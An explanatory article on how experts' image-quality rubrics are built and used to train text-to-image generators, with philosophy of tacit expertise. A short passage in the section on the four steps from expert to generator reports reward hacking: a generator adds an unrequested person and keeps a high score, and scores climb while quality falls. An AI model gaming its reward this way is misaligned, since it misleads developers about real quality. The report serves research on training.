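# Expert Rubrics for Image Quality and What Image Generators Learn from Them

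## What does it mean to put an expert's judgement of an image into a rubric?

A text-to-image generator is a model that produces pictures from a written description, called the prompt. Developers often train it in two stages, first on a very large set of captioned images and then on judgements of its own output, such as which of two pictures people prefer or how well a picture meets a list of requirements. A rubric is a written set of criteria that human or machine raters use to make such judgements. It divides quality into attributes, which are nameable aspects such as colour harmony in a painting or the shape of a lesion in a medical photograph. Putting an expert's judgement into a rubric means writing down what the expert looks for, so that other people or a model can reach the same judgements without the expert. A rubric is more faithful when their judgements are closer to the expert's.

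### One painting, two records

Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote a rubric with painting experts. Their paper, *Beyond Binary Preference*, describes a painting composed around a circle. The circular composition counts in the painting's favour, but nothing interrupts the circle's outline, a fault the experts give the negative label "close circle without shape breaking".

Suppose a rater compares this painting with another and picks it as the better one. Nobody who reads that overall judgement later can tell whether the circle helped, whether the rater noticed the closed outline, or whether the colour decided the matter. If the rater goes through the rubric instead, the record holds both labels, and a painter could act on them by keeping the circle and breaking its edge. But one good label and one bad label do not show how much the fault matters in this particular picture, or whether the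 painting is better than the other one.

In a second example, Meng and colleagues compare two images from the same prompt. One has a strong focal point but blurred edges, and the other has clear edges but faulty lighting. They conclude that neither is better in every respect, and that training should therefore not rest on a single winner. The example supports the first conclusion more firmly than the second, because an expert might well prefer one image and defend the choice, even though the labels alone would not predict it.

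They also describe three habits of expert judgement that a single score captures poorly. Experts consider several dimensions at once, they use labels more readily than numbers, and the labels that apply change from picture to picture. For example, asking whether the centre is clear makes sense for a composition that radiates from a centre, but much less sense for other compositions.

A single verdict also hides a lot when the raters are ordinary people. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, prints two pictures of the Grand Canal in Venice for a prompt that mentions two boats. Raters found one picture more beautiful and the other closer to the prompt, so the winner depends on the question. *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, by Liang, He and colleagues (2023), tested PickScore, a model trained on people's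 choices between two images and introduced in *Pick-a-Pic* by Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023). The correlation between PickScore's output and human scores was 0.35 for match with the prompt, 0.13 for aesthetics and 0.01 for plausibility, meaning whether bodies and objects look physically possible. The test itself may have lowered these correlations, because PickScore learned to rank images of one prompt and the test ran across many prompts. Even so, a correlation of 0.01 suggests that the overall choices carried very little information about flaws such as malformed hands.

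### From the expert to the generator

An expert's judgement of an image reaches a generator in four steps. The expert states criteria, raters apply them, researchers combine the labels into a training signal, and the generator is trained to optimise that signal. The rubric can become less faithful to the expert's judgement at each step.

Experts may notice more than they can name, and a single term may cover many things. Zhang and colleagues define aesthetics by composition, light contrast, colour matching, clarity, tone, style, depth of field, atmosphere and artistry, and their annotators gave one score from 1 to 5 for all of these together. Rubric writers must also decide what happens when criteria conflict. The instructions that Xu, Liu and colleagues published with *ImageReward* (2023) usually rank fidelity (a unicorn should have one horn) and harmlessness above match with the prompt.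 They make an exception for an image that matches the prompt clearly better and is only slightly worse on the other two criteria. The instructions mostly settle in advance conflicts that an expert could weigh image by image.

Two raters applying the same criterion may read it differently, which is a failure of reliability. They may also agree on a label that measures something other than the quality it names, which is a failure of validity. Sometimes raters lack information that the original judge had. When Kirstain and colleagues asked people to predict which image a user had chosen, they were right 68.0 per cent of the time, against 56.8 per cent for random guessing. They could read the prompt but did not know what picture the user had in mind when writing it. In the painting project, the rater was a model. A "domain-expert agent" labelled 10,277 paintings, and Meng and colleagues say only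 that a manual check found its accuracy acceptable.

Researchers usually simplify labels before training a model on them. Zhang and colleagues turned each pair of scores into a win, a loss or a tie, so a lead of 5 to 1 counts the same as a lead of 4 to 3. They then averaged the results of three annotators. Xu and colleagues went further and trained their model only on rankings. Their annotators had first scored every image for prompt match, fidelity and overall satisfaction, and ticked boxes for faults such as distorted bodies, but these criteria affected the model only by shaping how people ranked the images.

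A generator trained to raise a score will produce whatever raises it, including pictures that no rater ever had to judge. Reward hacking occurs when the training score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a generator trained for 500 steps on scores from the model introduced in *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025). Given a prompt for a conical chef's hat behind a round snowball, the generator added a person whom the prompt does not mention, and the score stayed high. Kao and colleagues chose this picture to argue for their own method, but *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern over whole training runs. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on predicted human preference alone, the score kept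 climbing while image quality levelled off and then fell.

Information lost at an early step is also missing from later steps. For instance, adding raters can average out individual mistakes, but it cannot restore a criterion that the expert never stated.

### How a generator learns from judgements

Most current image generators are diffusion models or close relatives. During training, a program takes a real image and adds random noise to it. A neural network receives the noisy image, the caption and the noise level, and has to predict the noise. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the squared distance between the true noise ε and the prediction:

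loss = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

Here x_t is the image after t steps of noising, c is the caption, and θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise, predicts the noise in it, removes a portion and repeats. Some newer generators, including FLUX.2, instead predict the direction from noise towards an image. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two approaches share the same core mathematics. Both form coarse structure first and fine detail later. Xu and colleagues saw this in their scores. Over a run of 40 steps, predicted quality was uniformly low for the first 15, and good and bad images became clearly distinguishable only after about 30.

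The noise-prediction loss doesn't measure whether an image is good. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason for adding a preference training stage, which pushes the generator towards images that people judge better.

One way to do this goes through a reward model, a model that takes a prompt and an image and returns a number r, its prediction of how well people would like the image. People find it easier to compare two images than to give a consistent mark to one, so researchers mostly train reward models on comparisons. They connect the scores to the choices with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

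P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the difference between two images' scores into the probability that the first is chosen. If the scores are equal, each image has a 50 per cent chance. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring image a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to give high probabilities to the images people chose, by minimising −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

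The formula matters for rubrics because it gives every image a single number. The model therefore cannot represent a circle of preferences, in which raters favour A over B for its colour, B over C for its composition and C over A for its drawing. It has to put the images in one order, and the score does not record the raters' reasons. Ma and colleagues reduce this problem slightly with a reward model that predicts a mean and a spread for each image. The spread can represent uncertainty where annotators disagree, but the model still places all images on one scale.

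Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to work. The generator produces several images for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring images more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original generator:

objective = average reward − β × KL(new generator, original generator)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the new generator's distribution of images has moved from the old generator's, and β sets the divergence's weight.

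Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues proposed it for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The method relies on a piece of algebra. The generator that best balances reward against the penalty gives each image x a probability proportional to p_ref(x) × exp(r(x)/β), where p_ref is the original generator's probability for that image. Solving for the reward gives β × log(p(x)/p_ref(x)), plus a term that is the same for every image of the prompt. In the Bradley–Terry formula only differences count, so the common term cancels. What remains is a loss that needs only the generator, its frozen original and pairs of images:

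loss = −log sigmoid( β × [ log(p_θ(A)/p_ref(A)) − log(p_θ(B)/p_ref(B)) ] )

People chose image A and rejected image B. The loss falls when training raises the probability of A more than that of B, both relative to the original generator.

Diffusion models need one more adjustment because p_θ(A) is hard to compute when countless sequences of noisy images can end in the same picture. Diffusion-DPO, a variant for images, compares errors in noise prediction instead. It rewards the new generator for improving on the original's predictions more for the chosen image than for the rejected one. Liu and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 3's developers used it on their large base model.

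DPO removes the reward model but keeps the optimising step, and Rafailov and colleagues left open how over-optimisation would appear there. Standard DPO also accepts only a winner and a loser, so anyone with attribute labels must either reduce them to that form or change the loss, as Meng and colleagues did.

### From single scores to written criteria

The first large collections of image judgements held ratings. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) describes two of them, AVA for photographs and Simulacra for generated images. Researchers used both to train a predictor of aesthetic scores, which then helped to select the training images for Stable Diffusion. In 2023 three groups published large sets of comparisons instead. Xu and colleagues hired annotators through a company and trained them on written instructions. Kirstain and colleagues built a web application where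 users typed their own prompts and, without a rubric, picked the better of two results or declared a tie. Wu and colleagues had contractors rank images from several generators and advised them to put beauty and fidelity before match with the prompt when the two conflicted.

The next datasets recorded more of each judgement. Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected scores for aesthetics, detail and prompt match as well as an overall score. Liang and colleagues had annotators mark where an image went wrong and which words of the prompt it failed to depict.

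| Dataset | Who judged | What they recorded | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trained annotators | Scores and faults, then a ranking | 136,892 pairs |
| Kirstain and colleagues | Users of a web application | A choice or a tie | Over 500,000 pairs |
| Wu and colleagues | 50 labellers, 7 checkers | A ranking | 798,090 choices |
| Liang and colleagues | Three annotators per image | Four scores, marked regions, marked words | 18,000 images |
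| Zhang and colleagues | Three annotators per pair | Three attribute scores and an overall score | 918,315 pairs |
| Ma and colleagues | 9 to 19 annotators per pair; Midjourney users | A choice | 1.17 million pairs |

Papers in this literature use the word "expert" loosely. Xu and colleagues call their comparisons expert comparisons, but the experts were contractors who had studied the labelling instructions. Wu and colleagues list their annotators as experts in a table but state elsewhere that these annotators had no special training in art. The "human experts" of Kirstain and colleagues were the researchers' friends and colleagues. Ma and colleagues did have 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs of images, and would-be annotators had to agree with the artists on at least 16 pairs out of 20. The artists' judgements were thus used to screen annotators, and the data do not include the artists'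 reasons.

In late 2025, researchers began using written criteria in training itself. In *RubricRL* (2025), a language model writes a checklist for each prompt, covering details such as the number of objects, their positions and the legibility of text. The same model then scores the image 0 or 1 on each item, and the reward is the average. Meng and colleagues followed with their attribute tree, a rubric that runs from broad dimensions down to specific labels.

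Kao and colleagues used a third method and learned the rubric from comparisons. They gave a vision-language model 256 pairs of images with people's choices, and had it explain each choice and turn the explanation into a general criterion. A second model, the judge, scored the images on every criterion. Logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes weak weights to zero, then selected the criteria that best predicted the choices. The final reward is a weighted sum of the scores on those criteria, fitted with the same sigmoid as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Two other works from 2026 also have models write the criteria. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) includes machine-written rubrics for image editing, including one against repetitive or tiled patterns in natural scenery, and *RubricRM* (2026) applies changing rubrics to both generation and editing.

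These rubrics look alike, but their criteria come from different places. Meng and colleagues started from painters' knowledge, *RubricRL* starts from the wording of the prompt, and Kao and colleagues started from the preferences of ordinary raters. A rubric based on raters' preferences can at best be faithful to those raters. Predicting their choices accurately does not show that a painter would recognise its criteria.

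The most recent systems use both kinds of record. Ban and colleagues trained a reward model on about five million votes by visitors to Arena, a website where people compare the outputs of rival models, and added machine-written checklists for each prompt. Another model then compared images from versions of FLUX.2-dev trained with these rewards against images from the original. The version trained on votes alone won 51 per cent of these comparisons, the version trained only on a checklist of requested content won 37 per cent, and the version trained on both won 59 per cent. Adding a checklist against unwanted additions, applied only where the prompt called for a strict reading, raised the figure to 64 per cent. In blind votes by Arena's visitors, that last version scored 1190 on the site's rating scale, against 1133 for the original.

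## How do experts break image quality into attributes?

The attribute tree that Meng and colleagues wrote with painting experts is one of the most detailed rubrics for image generators. Other groups divided quality differently. For example, a dermatologist wrote five yes-or-no criteria for each of 20 skin diseases, and a computer vision team gathered its criteria from sentences in published papers.

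### The painting tree

The tree has seven root dimensions: composition, colour relationships, light and shadow, brushwork and texture, edge relationships, perspective and space, and shape and form. These divide repeatedly into sub-dimensions, for five levels in all. The branches end in 246 pairs of labels, each with one positive and one negative label. Meng and colleagues defined the pairs by hand with the experts, but do not report how many experts took part or how the group settled disagreements.

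Composition shows how the branching works. It has five sub-dimensions: composition category, visual guidance, richness, visual equilibrium and visual rhythm. The composition category covers symmetry, asymmetry and geometry. Geometry includes the circular composition, and the matching fault is the closed circle that nothing interrupts. The whole path is:

composition → composition category → geometry → circular composition (fault: closed circle with no shape breaking it)

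A label's place in the tree also affects which other labels can accompany it. Symmetry and geometry are separate branches, so a painting can be both symmetrical about an axis and circular. Labels that share an immediate parent can rule each other out. For example, a composition cannot be both an upward triangle and a circle, so no painting could earn all 246 positive labels. Meng and colleagues add that an image with more positive labels is not necessarily better, because different criteria apply to different images. They count only the negative labels when they compare generators.

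### What the tree assumes about experts

The design is based on the three habits of expert judgement that Meng and colleagues describe. They say they observed these habits while working with the experts and that earlier research is consistent with their observations. They illustrate the habits with examples but do not measure them.

The easiest claim to accept is that experts look at several dimensions at once, and nearly every recent rubric reflects it. In the tree, these dimensions are also nested. A judgement about composition is made up of judgements about balance, rhythm and the type of composition, each of which has its own parts.

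Experts can also work with numbers, so the claim that they use labels instead of scores is harder to accept as a general rule. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), 15 experts judged 150 paintings on five aesthetic dimensions, both by scoring them and by comparing them in pairs, which produced 45,900 pairwise judgements. Five experts were assigned to each of three categories (flower-and-bird, landscape and figure painting). A better argument for labels is that they are more informative. A painter cannot learn from a score of 2 out of 5 for composition whether the circle is closed or the centre is unclear.

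The third claim, that criteria change with the image, affects the design most. For instance, the label "ambiguous center" applies only to compositions that radiate from a point. The program that labels the paintings therefore uses only the relevant part of the tree for each picture.

*ArtiMuse* (2025), a project on judging the aesthetics of images, takes the opposite approach. Its researchers consulted art experts and settled on eight attributes for every kind of image, from photographs to generated pictures:

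- composition and design
- visual elements and structure
- technical execution
- originality and creativity
- theme and communication
- emotion and viewer response
- overall gestalt
- comprehensive evaluation

Experts then wrote an analysis of each image under each heading and gave the image an overall score.

The two designs conflict less than they seem to. A broad heading such as composition applies to any picture, while a question about a clear centre applies only to some. *ArtiMuse* has fixed headings, but experts answer in their own words, so they can still mention a closed circle when there is one. The painting tree needs a label for that remark in advance. Labels make the answers easier to count and compare, but experts can record only the faults that have one.

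The *ArtiMuse* list also shows how much the choice of root dimensions matters. The painting tree's seven dimensions all concern how a picture is made and leave out originality, theme and emotion, which are three of the eight headings in *ArtiMuse*. Two more, overall gestalt and comprehensive evaluation, concern the picture as a whole, so *ArtiMuse* includes overall judgement even though it divides quality into parts.

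Criteria can also depend on what an image is for, because a well-composed picture may still be wrong for its purpose. A rubric that covers only the picture itself will miss this. *AesCanvas* (2026) contains 519,136 pairs of an instruction and a written critique, covering photographs, paintings and virtual images along selected dimensions. It also has 301 cases about suitability, each of which describes a situation where someone would use an image and offers two or three answers, with a reason for the correct one.

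### Merits and faults in the same picture

Some pairs of labels are opposites, such as "clear edges" and "blurred edges", since the same edge can hardly be both. Other pairs can describe the same painting. A painting with the fault of a closed circle must also have the merit of a circular composition, because the fault is that nothing breaks the circle.

Meng and colleagues explain this by the order of labelling. The positive labels come first, follow from the picture's content and, in their account, describe the picture completely. The negative labels only mark faults, so the picture gets one alongside the matching positive label when the painter has not properly carried out what the positive label names.

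This makes a positive label partly a description as well as praise. "Circular composition" records what kind of picture the painter attempted. The negative label then records a failure in that attempt, so readers need the positive label to understand it. In the example Meng and colleagues use, a closed circle, the fault is a lack of elements that break the shape. Many paintings with no circle also lack such elements, but in those paintings it is not a fault.

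Anyone who uses such labels for training or evaluation has to keep the common faults linked to the kinds of picture in which they occur, because a list of faults alone would be a less faithful rubric. This dependence on the kind of picture also makes fault counts harder to interpret. A painting that attempts little has fewer ways to fail, so a low count may reflect either skill or a lack of ambition. A count of negative labels alone cannot separate these cases, though the positive labels could help.

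### A checklist for each skin disease

Dermatology offers a simpler kind of expert rubric. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Approved*, wanted to generate photographs of skin diseases that they could use to train diagnostic models. Ordinary generators often produce pictures that look realistic but are medically wrong. Their method, MAGIC, relies on checklists designed by an experienced dermatologist. Each disease has five criteria, always under the same headings, and each criterion takes a yes or a no. With 20 diseases, this makes 100 criteria. Two of the checklists, slightly shortened, read as follows:

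| Heading | Erythema multiforme | Vitiligo |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Hands, feet, arms, legs; sometimes lips, mouth or eyes | Face, hands, feet, arms, legs, genitals; possible anywhere |
| Lesion type | Target-like lesions with concentric rings | Patches without pigment, with well-defined borders |
| Shape and size | Round, 1–3 cm, with a dark centre, a pale ring and an outer red ring | Irregular, often symmetrical; may grow over time |
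| Colour | Dark red or purple centre, lighter ring, red outer zone; the centre may be greyish or darker on dark skin | White or pale against the surrounding skin |
| Texture | Mostly flat; the centre may be raised or blistered | Normal skin, with no scaling or thickening |

The headings stay the same, but what counts as a yes depends on the disease requested in the prompt, whereas the criteria in the painting tree depend on what the finished picture contains. For example, scaly skin counts in favour of a picture of psoriasis but against one of vitiligo. Many of the disease criteria for colour also allow for skin tone. Psoriasis should look pink or red with silvery scales on light skin, and purple or dark brown with greyish scales on dark skin.

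The dermatologist had an advantage over the painters because reference works already describe these diseases. Wang and colleagues chose the 20 conditions because they had the most images in the dataset and because reputable clinical sources, such as the Mayo Clinic and the Cleveland Clinic, have well-established descriptions of them. Clinicians then verified the checklists. This approach would be harder to apply to a disease with few images or no settled description.

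The researchers also wanted criteria that a vision-language model could easily check, but some of the wording does not suit a photograph. The checklist for squamous cell carcinoma includes firmness when pressed and possible rapid growth, and the one for scabies includes burrows that feel like slight ridges. A judge cannot check these things from a single picture. Other criteria exclude very little. Melanoma "can appear anywhere", so almost any location passes, although the checklist also lists the palms, the soles and under the nails as common sites on darker skin.

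Wang and colleagues use the answers to compare two images by counting the criteria each one meets. If neither image meets more than two, both lose. If they tie on three or more, both win. Otherwise, the image with the higher total wins. Every criterion counts the same, so an image of erythema multiforme that meets every criterion except the target-like lesions would beat one that has these lesions but fails on location and texture, by four points to three. A dermatologist might well choose the second image, since target-like lesions are a distinctive sign of the disease.

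The checklists also deliberately leave out sharpness, lighting and framing, because their only purpose is to establish whether the picture shows the disease as clinical sources describe it.

### General rubrics written by researchers

Rubrics for text-to-image generation have to cover portraits, landscapes, posters and much else, and researchers have mostly written these rubrics themselves. *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses five dimensions for images: composition, quality, fidelity, match with the prompt, and safety and emotion. It divides these into 18 sub-dimensions and then into 61 yes-or-no questions.

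The questions began as graded scales. The scale for clarity, for example, had the grades very clear, clear, ordinary, blurry and completely blurry. The researchers turned these into four yes-or-no questions, which ask whether the image is very clear, whether it is clear, whether it avoids being blurry and whether it avoids being completely blurry. A clear image gets three yeses and a blurry one gets one, so the number of yeses gives the original grade. Together the answers still place each image on a scale from worse to better, even though they look like the labels of the painting tree.

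*VisionReward* draws on expert knowledge mainly through annotator training. Xu, Huang and colleagues worked with a specialised company that trained and selected the annotators and inspected their work. A guide defined each judgement and gave more than ten examples of it. Most of the criteria apply to every image, but questions about hands or faces apply only to images that show them.

*HPSv3++* (2026), which extends the reward model of Ma and colleagues, uses just two axes, aesthetic quality and how faithfully an image follows the prompt, including the objects, their attributes, their positions and any text. Annotators compared pairs of images from the same generator and chose the better one on each axis. The final dataset has about 95,000 pairs for prompt following and 117,000 for aesthetics.

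The aesthetic axis is broad, covering composition, colour harmony, plausible anatomy, clear faces, physical common sense, realistic textures and the absence of obvious traces of AI generation. Liang and colleagues had scored plausibility separately. On the combined axis, a beautifully composed portrait with six fingers may rank above or below a dull but correct one, and, as with an overall judgement, the ranking does not show why.

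*Next Token Is Enough* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a rubric for ordinary photographs of places such as restaurants, hotels and tourist attractions, with ten attributes on three levels. The low level includes clarity, exposure and saturation. The middle level includes whether the subject is complete, whether the subject or background is cluttered and whether the camera was level. For attributes on these two levels, annotators choose a category, such as cluttered, moderately cluttered or uncluttered. At the high level, they score composition and how eye-catching the photograph is from 1 to 10 and give reasons.

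This mixture of answers suits the attributes because a camera is either roughly level or not, while composition varies by degree. But the rubric was still hard to apply, and professionally trained annotators gave widely varying labels. Li and colleagues then assigned each attribute to particular annotators, whose answers became more neutral and cautious as they worked through more images. In the end, the researchers had a model label the photographs first and asked people to correct its obvious errors.

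### Criteria laid down and criteria extracted

In all these projects, someone decided beforehand what raters should look for. Researchers can also extract criteria from judgements people have already made. *VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) did this with computer vision papers. Their authors often show the results of several methods side by side and say which is better and in what respect, such as sharper edges or a more complete surface. To test whether vision-language judges agree with these claims, the researchers needed a list of the criteria used in them.

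They collected 9,228 claims from 1,409 papers presented at two leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. They began with open coding, a qualitative research method in which each statement gets a short label, or code, without a list prepared in advance. They then merged duplicates and synonyms, which reduced the codes to 447 candidate criteria. A program grouped these by similarity of meaning into 60 clusters, and the same procedure arranged the clusters under six axes. Three language models independently drafted the codes and names, and human reviewers compared the drafts and wrote every final label. The reviewers also checked the clusters against example claims, split or merged those that overlapped, and removed those with few claims. This left 51 specific criteria, or leaves.

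The six axes are image appearance, object form, scene layout, relations between things, fidelity to a reference image and match with the prompt. Every claim goes under exactly one axis, and a fixed order of priority settles doubtful cases. For example, a claim about an object's shape belongs to reference fidelity if it compares the object with a visible target, and to object form if there is no target. Vu and colleagues therefore classify a criterion partly by the evidence available for it, while the painting tree groups criteria by what the picture looks like.

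Extraction has the advantage that each criterion can be traced to judgements someone made. It also lets researchers check coverage, and the vocabulary fits 96 per cent of the 1,486 figures that annotators examined. The painting tree has no comparable percentage, so there is no way to know how often painters find a fault it has no label for.

But people do not say everything they notice, and authors will tend to mention the qualities in which their method does well. In the 309 questions that Vu and colleagues use to test judges, the winning image always comes from the paper's own method or a variant of it. A paper's topic also affects which qualities authors mention. In papers on 3D reconstruction, 57.8 per cent of claims fall under just three leaves of object form, so a list drawn only from those papers would look very different. A rare but serious fault could also disappear, because the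 reviewers removed clusters with few claims. An expert who writes a rubric directly can include such a fault.

The extracted leaves also name topics more than they set standards. The leaf for blur covers loss of focus and smearing, but it doesn't specify how much blur is too much or whether a blurred background might be a good choice. The dermatologist's checklists do set standards, because they describe what a lesion should look like. The criteria that Kao and colleagues learned come even less directly from the people who judged the images, because a model supplied the reasons.

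| Rubric | Who set the criteria | How they derived them | Number | Answer format | Varies with the image? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Painting experts and researchers | From the experts' knowledge | 7 dimensions, 246 pairs of labels | Positive and negative labels | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | A dermatologist | From clinical descriptions | 5 for each of 20 diseases | Yes or no | With the requested disease and often skin tone |
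| *ArtiMuse* | Researchers advised by art experts | Through consultations | 8 attributes | Written analysis, plus an overall score | No, but the text can adapt |
| Xu, Huang and colleagues | Researchers | By splitting graded scales | 5 dimensions, 61 questions | Yes or no | Slightly, as with hands and faces |
| *HPSv3++* | Researchers | By separating prompt match from aesthetics | 2 axes | Choice between two images | No |
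| Li and colleagues | Researchers | By dividing perception into three levels | 10 attributes | Scores with reasons, and categories | No |
| Vu and colleagues | Researchers, from other authors' claims | By coding and clustering | 6 axes, 51 leaves | Choice of the best image on one criterion | Yes, with the claim |

The numbers in the table are hard to compare because the same word can stand for different amounts of detail. Composition is a root dimension with five sub-dimensions in the painting tree, a heading for a written analysis in *ArtiMuse*, a score from 1 to 10 for Li and colleagues, and one leaf out of 51 for Vu and colleagues. A longer rubric may also cover more subjects rather than go into more detail. The 51 leaves include noise, camera geometry and the legibility of text, but cover little about composition.

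Rubrics can also differ on whether an attribute is good. In the painting tree, symmetry and asymmetry are two types of composition, and a painting can succeed or fail with either. *VisionReward* puts symmetry at the top of a scale and asymmetry at the bottom, and one of its questions is whether the image avoids asymmetry. An asymmetrical painting that an expert admires would lose points on that scale, even if every annotator answered the question correctly.

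## Can an expert's judgement be put into words at all?

Every rubric described so far assumes that experts can say what they look for. Philosophers and psychologists disputed this long before anyone trained an image generator. They disagreed partly about whether a description must guarantee the expert's verdict or only predict it most of the time. Some arguments that a description can't guarantee the verdict don't rule out that it could predict it.

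### Why a list of features is never enough

The best-known argument against a guarantee comes from the philosopher Frank Sibley's *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), which begins by distinguishing two kinds of remarks about art. Anyone with normal eyes and intelligence can see that a painting uses pale colours or has kneeling figures in the foreground. Seeing that it is serene, delicate or unbalanced takes taste, by which Sibley means an ability to notice things rather than personal liking. He calls words that can only be applied with taste "aesthetic terms".

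Sibley accepts that aesthetic qualities depend on ordinary visible features. A picture may lack balance because one brightly lit group of figures stands far off to the left. But he denies that any list of such features can settle whether an aesthetic term applies, and he argues for this by comparing aesthetic terms with other concepts:

- "Square" has strict conditions, namely four equal sides and four right angles.
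- "Intelligent" has an open list of conditions. Skill at chess counts towards intelligence and never against it, and nobody can deny that a person with enough such abilities is intelligent.
- "Contract" has conditions that can be defeated. Offer and acceptance make a contract unless there was fraud, duress or something similar.
- "Delicate" has no conditions of these kinds. A vase can be pale pink, slightly curved and lightly mottled, and still not be delicate.

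Pale colours and slim shapes are typical of delicate pictures, but equally of insipid or washed-out ones, so a person who knows only the features cannot tell which word fits. The same pale colour may also make one picture delicate and spoil another. Sibley thinks that even an exact name or sample for every shade and curve would not help, because a quality like delicacy depends on the whole combination of features. In his view, a list of features can only rule a quality out. For instance, a picture made entirely of very pale blue and grey bars on a fawn ground cannot be garish.

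If Sibley is right, making a rubric longer does not solve the problem. The painting tree of Meng and colleagues contains both kinds of word. Almost anyone can check whether something interrupts the outline of a circle, but the answer does not guarantee that the composition works. "Visual equilibrium" comes closer to naming what the expert sees, but a rater needs taste to apply it. On this view, a rubric can direct the attention of raters who already have some taste but cannot give taste to those who have none. The argument applies much less to the dermatologist's checklists, because people can learn to check a lesion's size, colour and rings without any sense of beauty.

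Sibley also imagines a man without taste who hides the fact by working out rules from careful observation. The man often says the right thing, but Sibley objects that he has only guessed, and that a slight change in an object could ruin his calculations at any moment. That is a good objection to calling him a critic. But someone who needs labels on ten thousand paintings cares more about how often he is wrong, which Sibley's argument cannot settle. Researchers could find out by taking pictures that experts have judged, altering one colour or moving one figure, and seeing whether the judgements made through the rubric change when the experts' judgements do.

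As with the labels for the circular painting, knowing a picture's aesthetic qualities does not settle whether it is better than another. Sibley treats this as a separate question, and *Aesthetic and Non‐Aesthetic* (reprinted in 2001) sets verdicts apart as purely evaluative. *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified* (2009) starts from Sibley's position and argues that aesthetic qualities have no common measure even in very similar works, so there is no rational basis for calling one work better than another. This argument would undermine an expert's unaided choice as much as a rubric, which makes it hard to use against rubrics in particular. People still choose between pictures, and their choices may be predictable even if nobody can justify them.

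### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, made a broader claim about skill. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can recognise a familiar face among thousands but usually cannot say how. Polanyi considered an objection based on a new police method, in which witnesses used pictures of noses, mouths and other features to assemble a fair likeness of a face they could not describe. The method shows that some tacit knowledge can be communicated, but a witness still has to match the remembered nose to one of the pictures and cannot say how he does that.

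A rubric with many labels works rather like the police collection. A painter who could not explain what bothers her about a composition may recognise the fault at once when she sees the label for it. But knowing a label doesn't give someone the skill of matching it to a picture. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi describes a medical student taking a course on chest X-rays. At first the student sees only the heart, the ribs and a few blotches, and the experts seem to be inventing what they talk about. After weeks of looking at cases while listening to them, the student begins to understand the words and the pictures together, and to see the lungs and the signs of disease.

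Sibley gives a similar account of how critics persuade people. They point at a line or a patch of colour, use metaphors, compare the picture with a Rembrandt, ask how flat it would look with a lighter yellow, repeat themselves and gesture. He thinks children learn words like "graceful" in much the same way. A criterion written as a line of text loses most of this, though comparison pictures can preserve some of it. The annotation guide for *VisionReward*, with its many examples, is closer to Polanyi's X-ray course than a bare list of questions would be.

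An experiment could test how much written criteria help raters judge images as experts do. One group of raters could study only the criteria, another only pictures with the experts' verdicts, and a third both. If the second and third groups agreed with the experts equally often on new images, the written criteria would be adding little to the pictures and verdicts.

### Criteria fixed before the work is seen

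Teachers face this problem when they grade essays and designs. In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009), D. Royce Sadler, a researcher in higher education, examines the common practice of announcing criteria in advance, scoring each piece of work on them and combining the scores into a grade. He raises two difficulties that also apply directly to images.

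The total score on a rubric can disagree with the teacher's judgement of the whole. A piece of work can do well on every criterion and still be dull, or have obvious weaknesses and still be brilliant. The teacher then has to accept a grade she believes is wrong or adjust the scores until they produce the grade she wanted. If she adjusts the scores, they no longer show what she thought about each criterion. An annotator who raises a picture's composition score because they like the picture creates the same problem, and nobody who reads the data later can detect it.

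The other difficulty is that a piece of work can require a criterion that nobody had listed. Sadler's *Formative Assessment and the Design of Instructional Systems* (1989) distinguishes manifest criteria, which the judge consciously attends to, from latent ones, which stay in the background until something unusual in the work makes them relevant. For example, a judge of portraits may already expect shadows to fall in one direction but have no reason to list that criterion until a portrait has shadows falling in two.

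This means a rubric can never be declared complete, but it can still be useful. Its writers can add latent criteria as they notice them, and they can give raters a space to describe faults that have no label. How often raters use that space would show how much the rubric misses. If new faults become rare after a few hundred pictures, the list is nearly sufficient for pictures of that kind, though a new style of picture could require more criteria. Sadler's remedy in the earlier article is to give students direct experience of judging work, which again relies on cases more than definitions.

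### Does giving reasons spoil the judgement?

There is also some evidence that looking for words changes the judgement. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared students' preferences with those of experts in two studies. In the first, 49 students tasted five strawberry jams. The magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked the jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th, according to a teaching version of the experiment published by JoVE. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the others wrote about their choice of university subject. Then everyone rated the jams.

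The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* describes a study in which students rated five jams that experts had ranked. The students' ratings correlated 0.55 with the experts' ranking if they had not analysed their reasons, but only 0.11, close to no relationship, if they had. The article cautions that most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so they may have forgotten some of what they tasted. In an early version of the study, students who gave their reasons straight after each jam agreed better with the experts, but there were only five such students.

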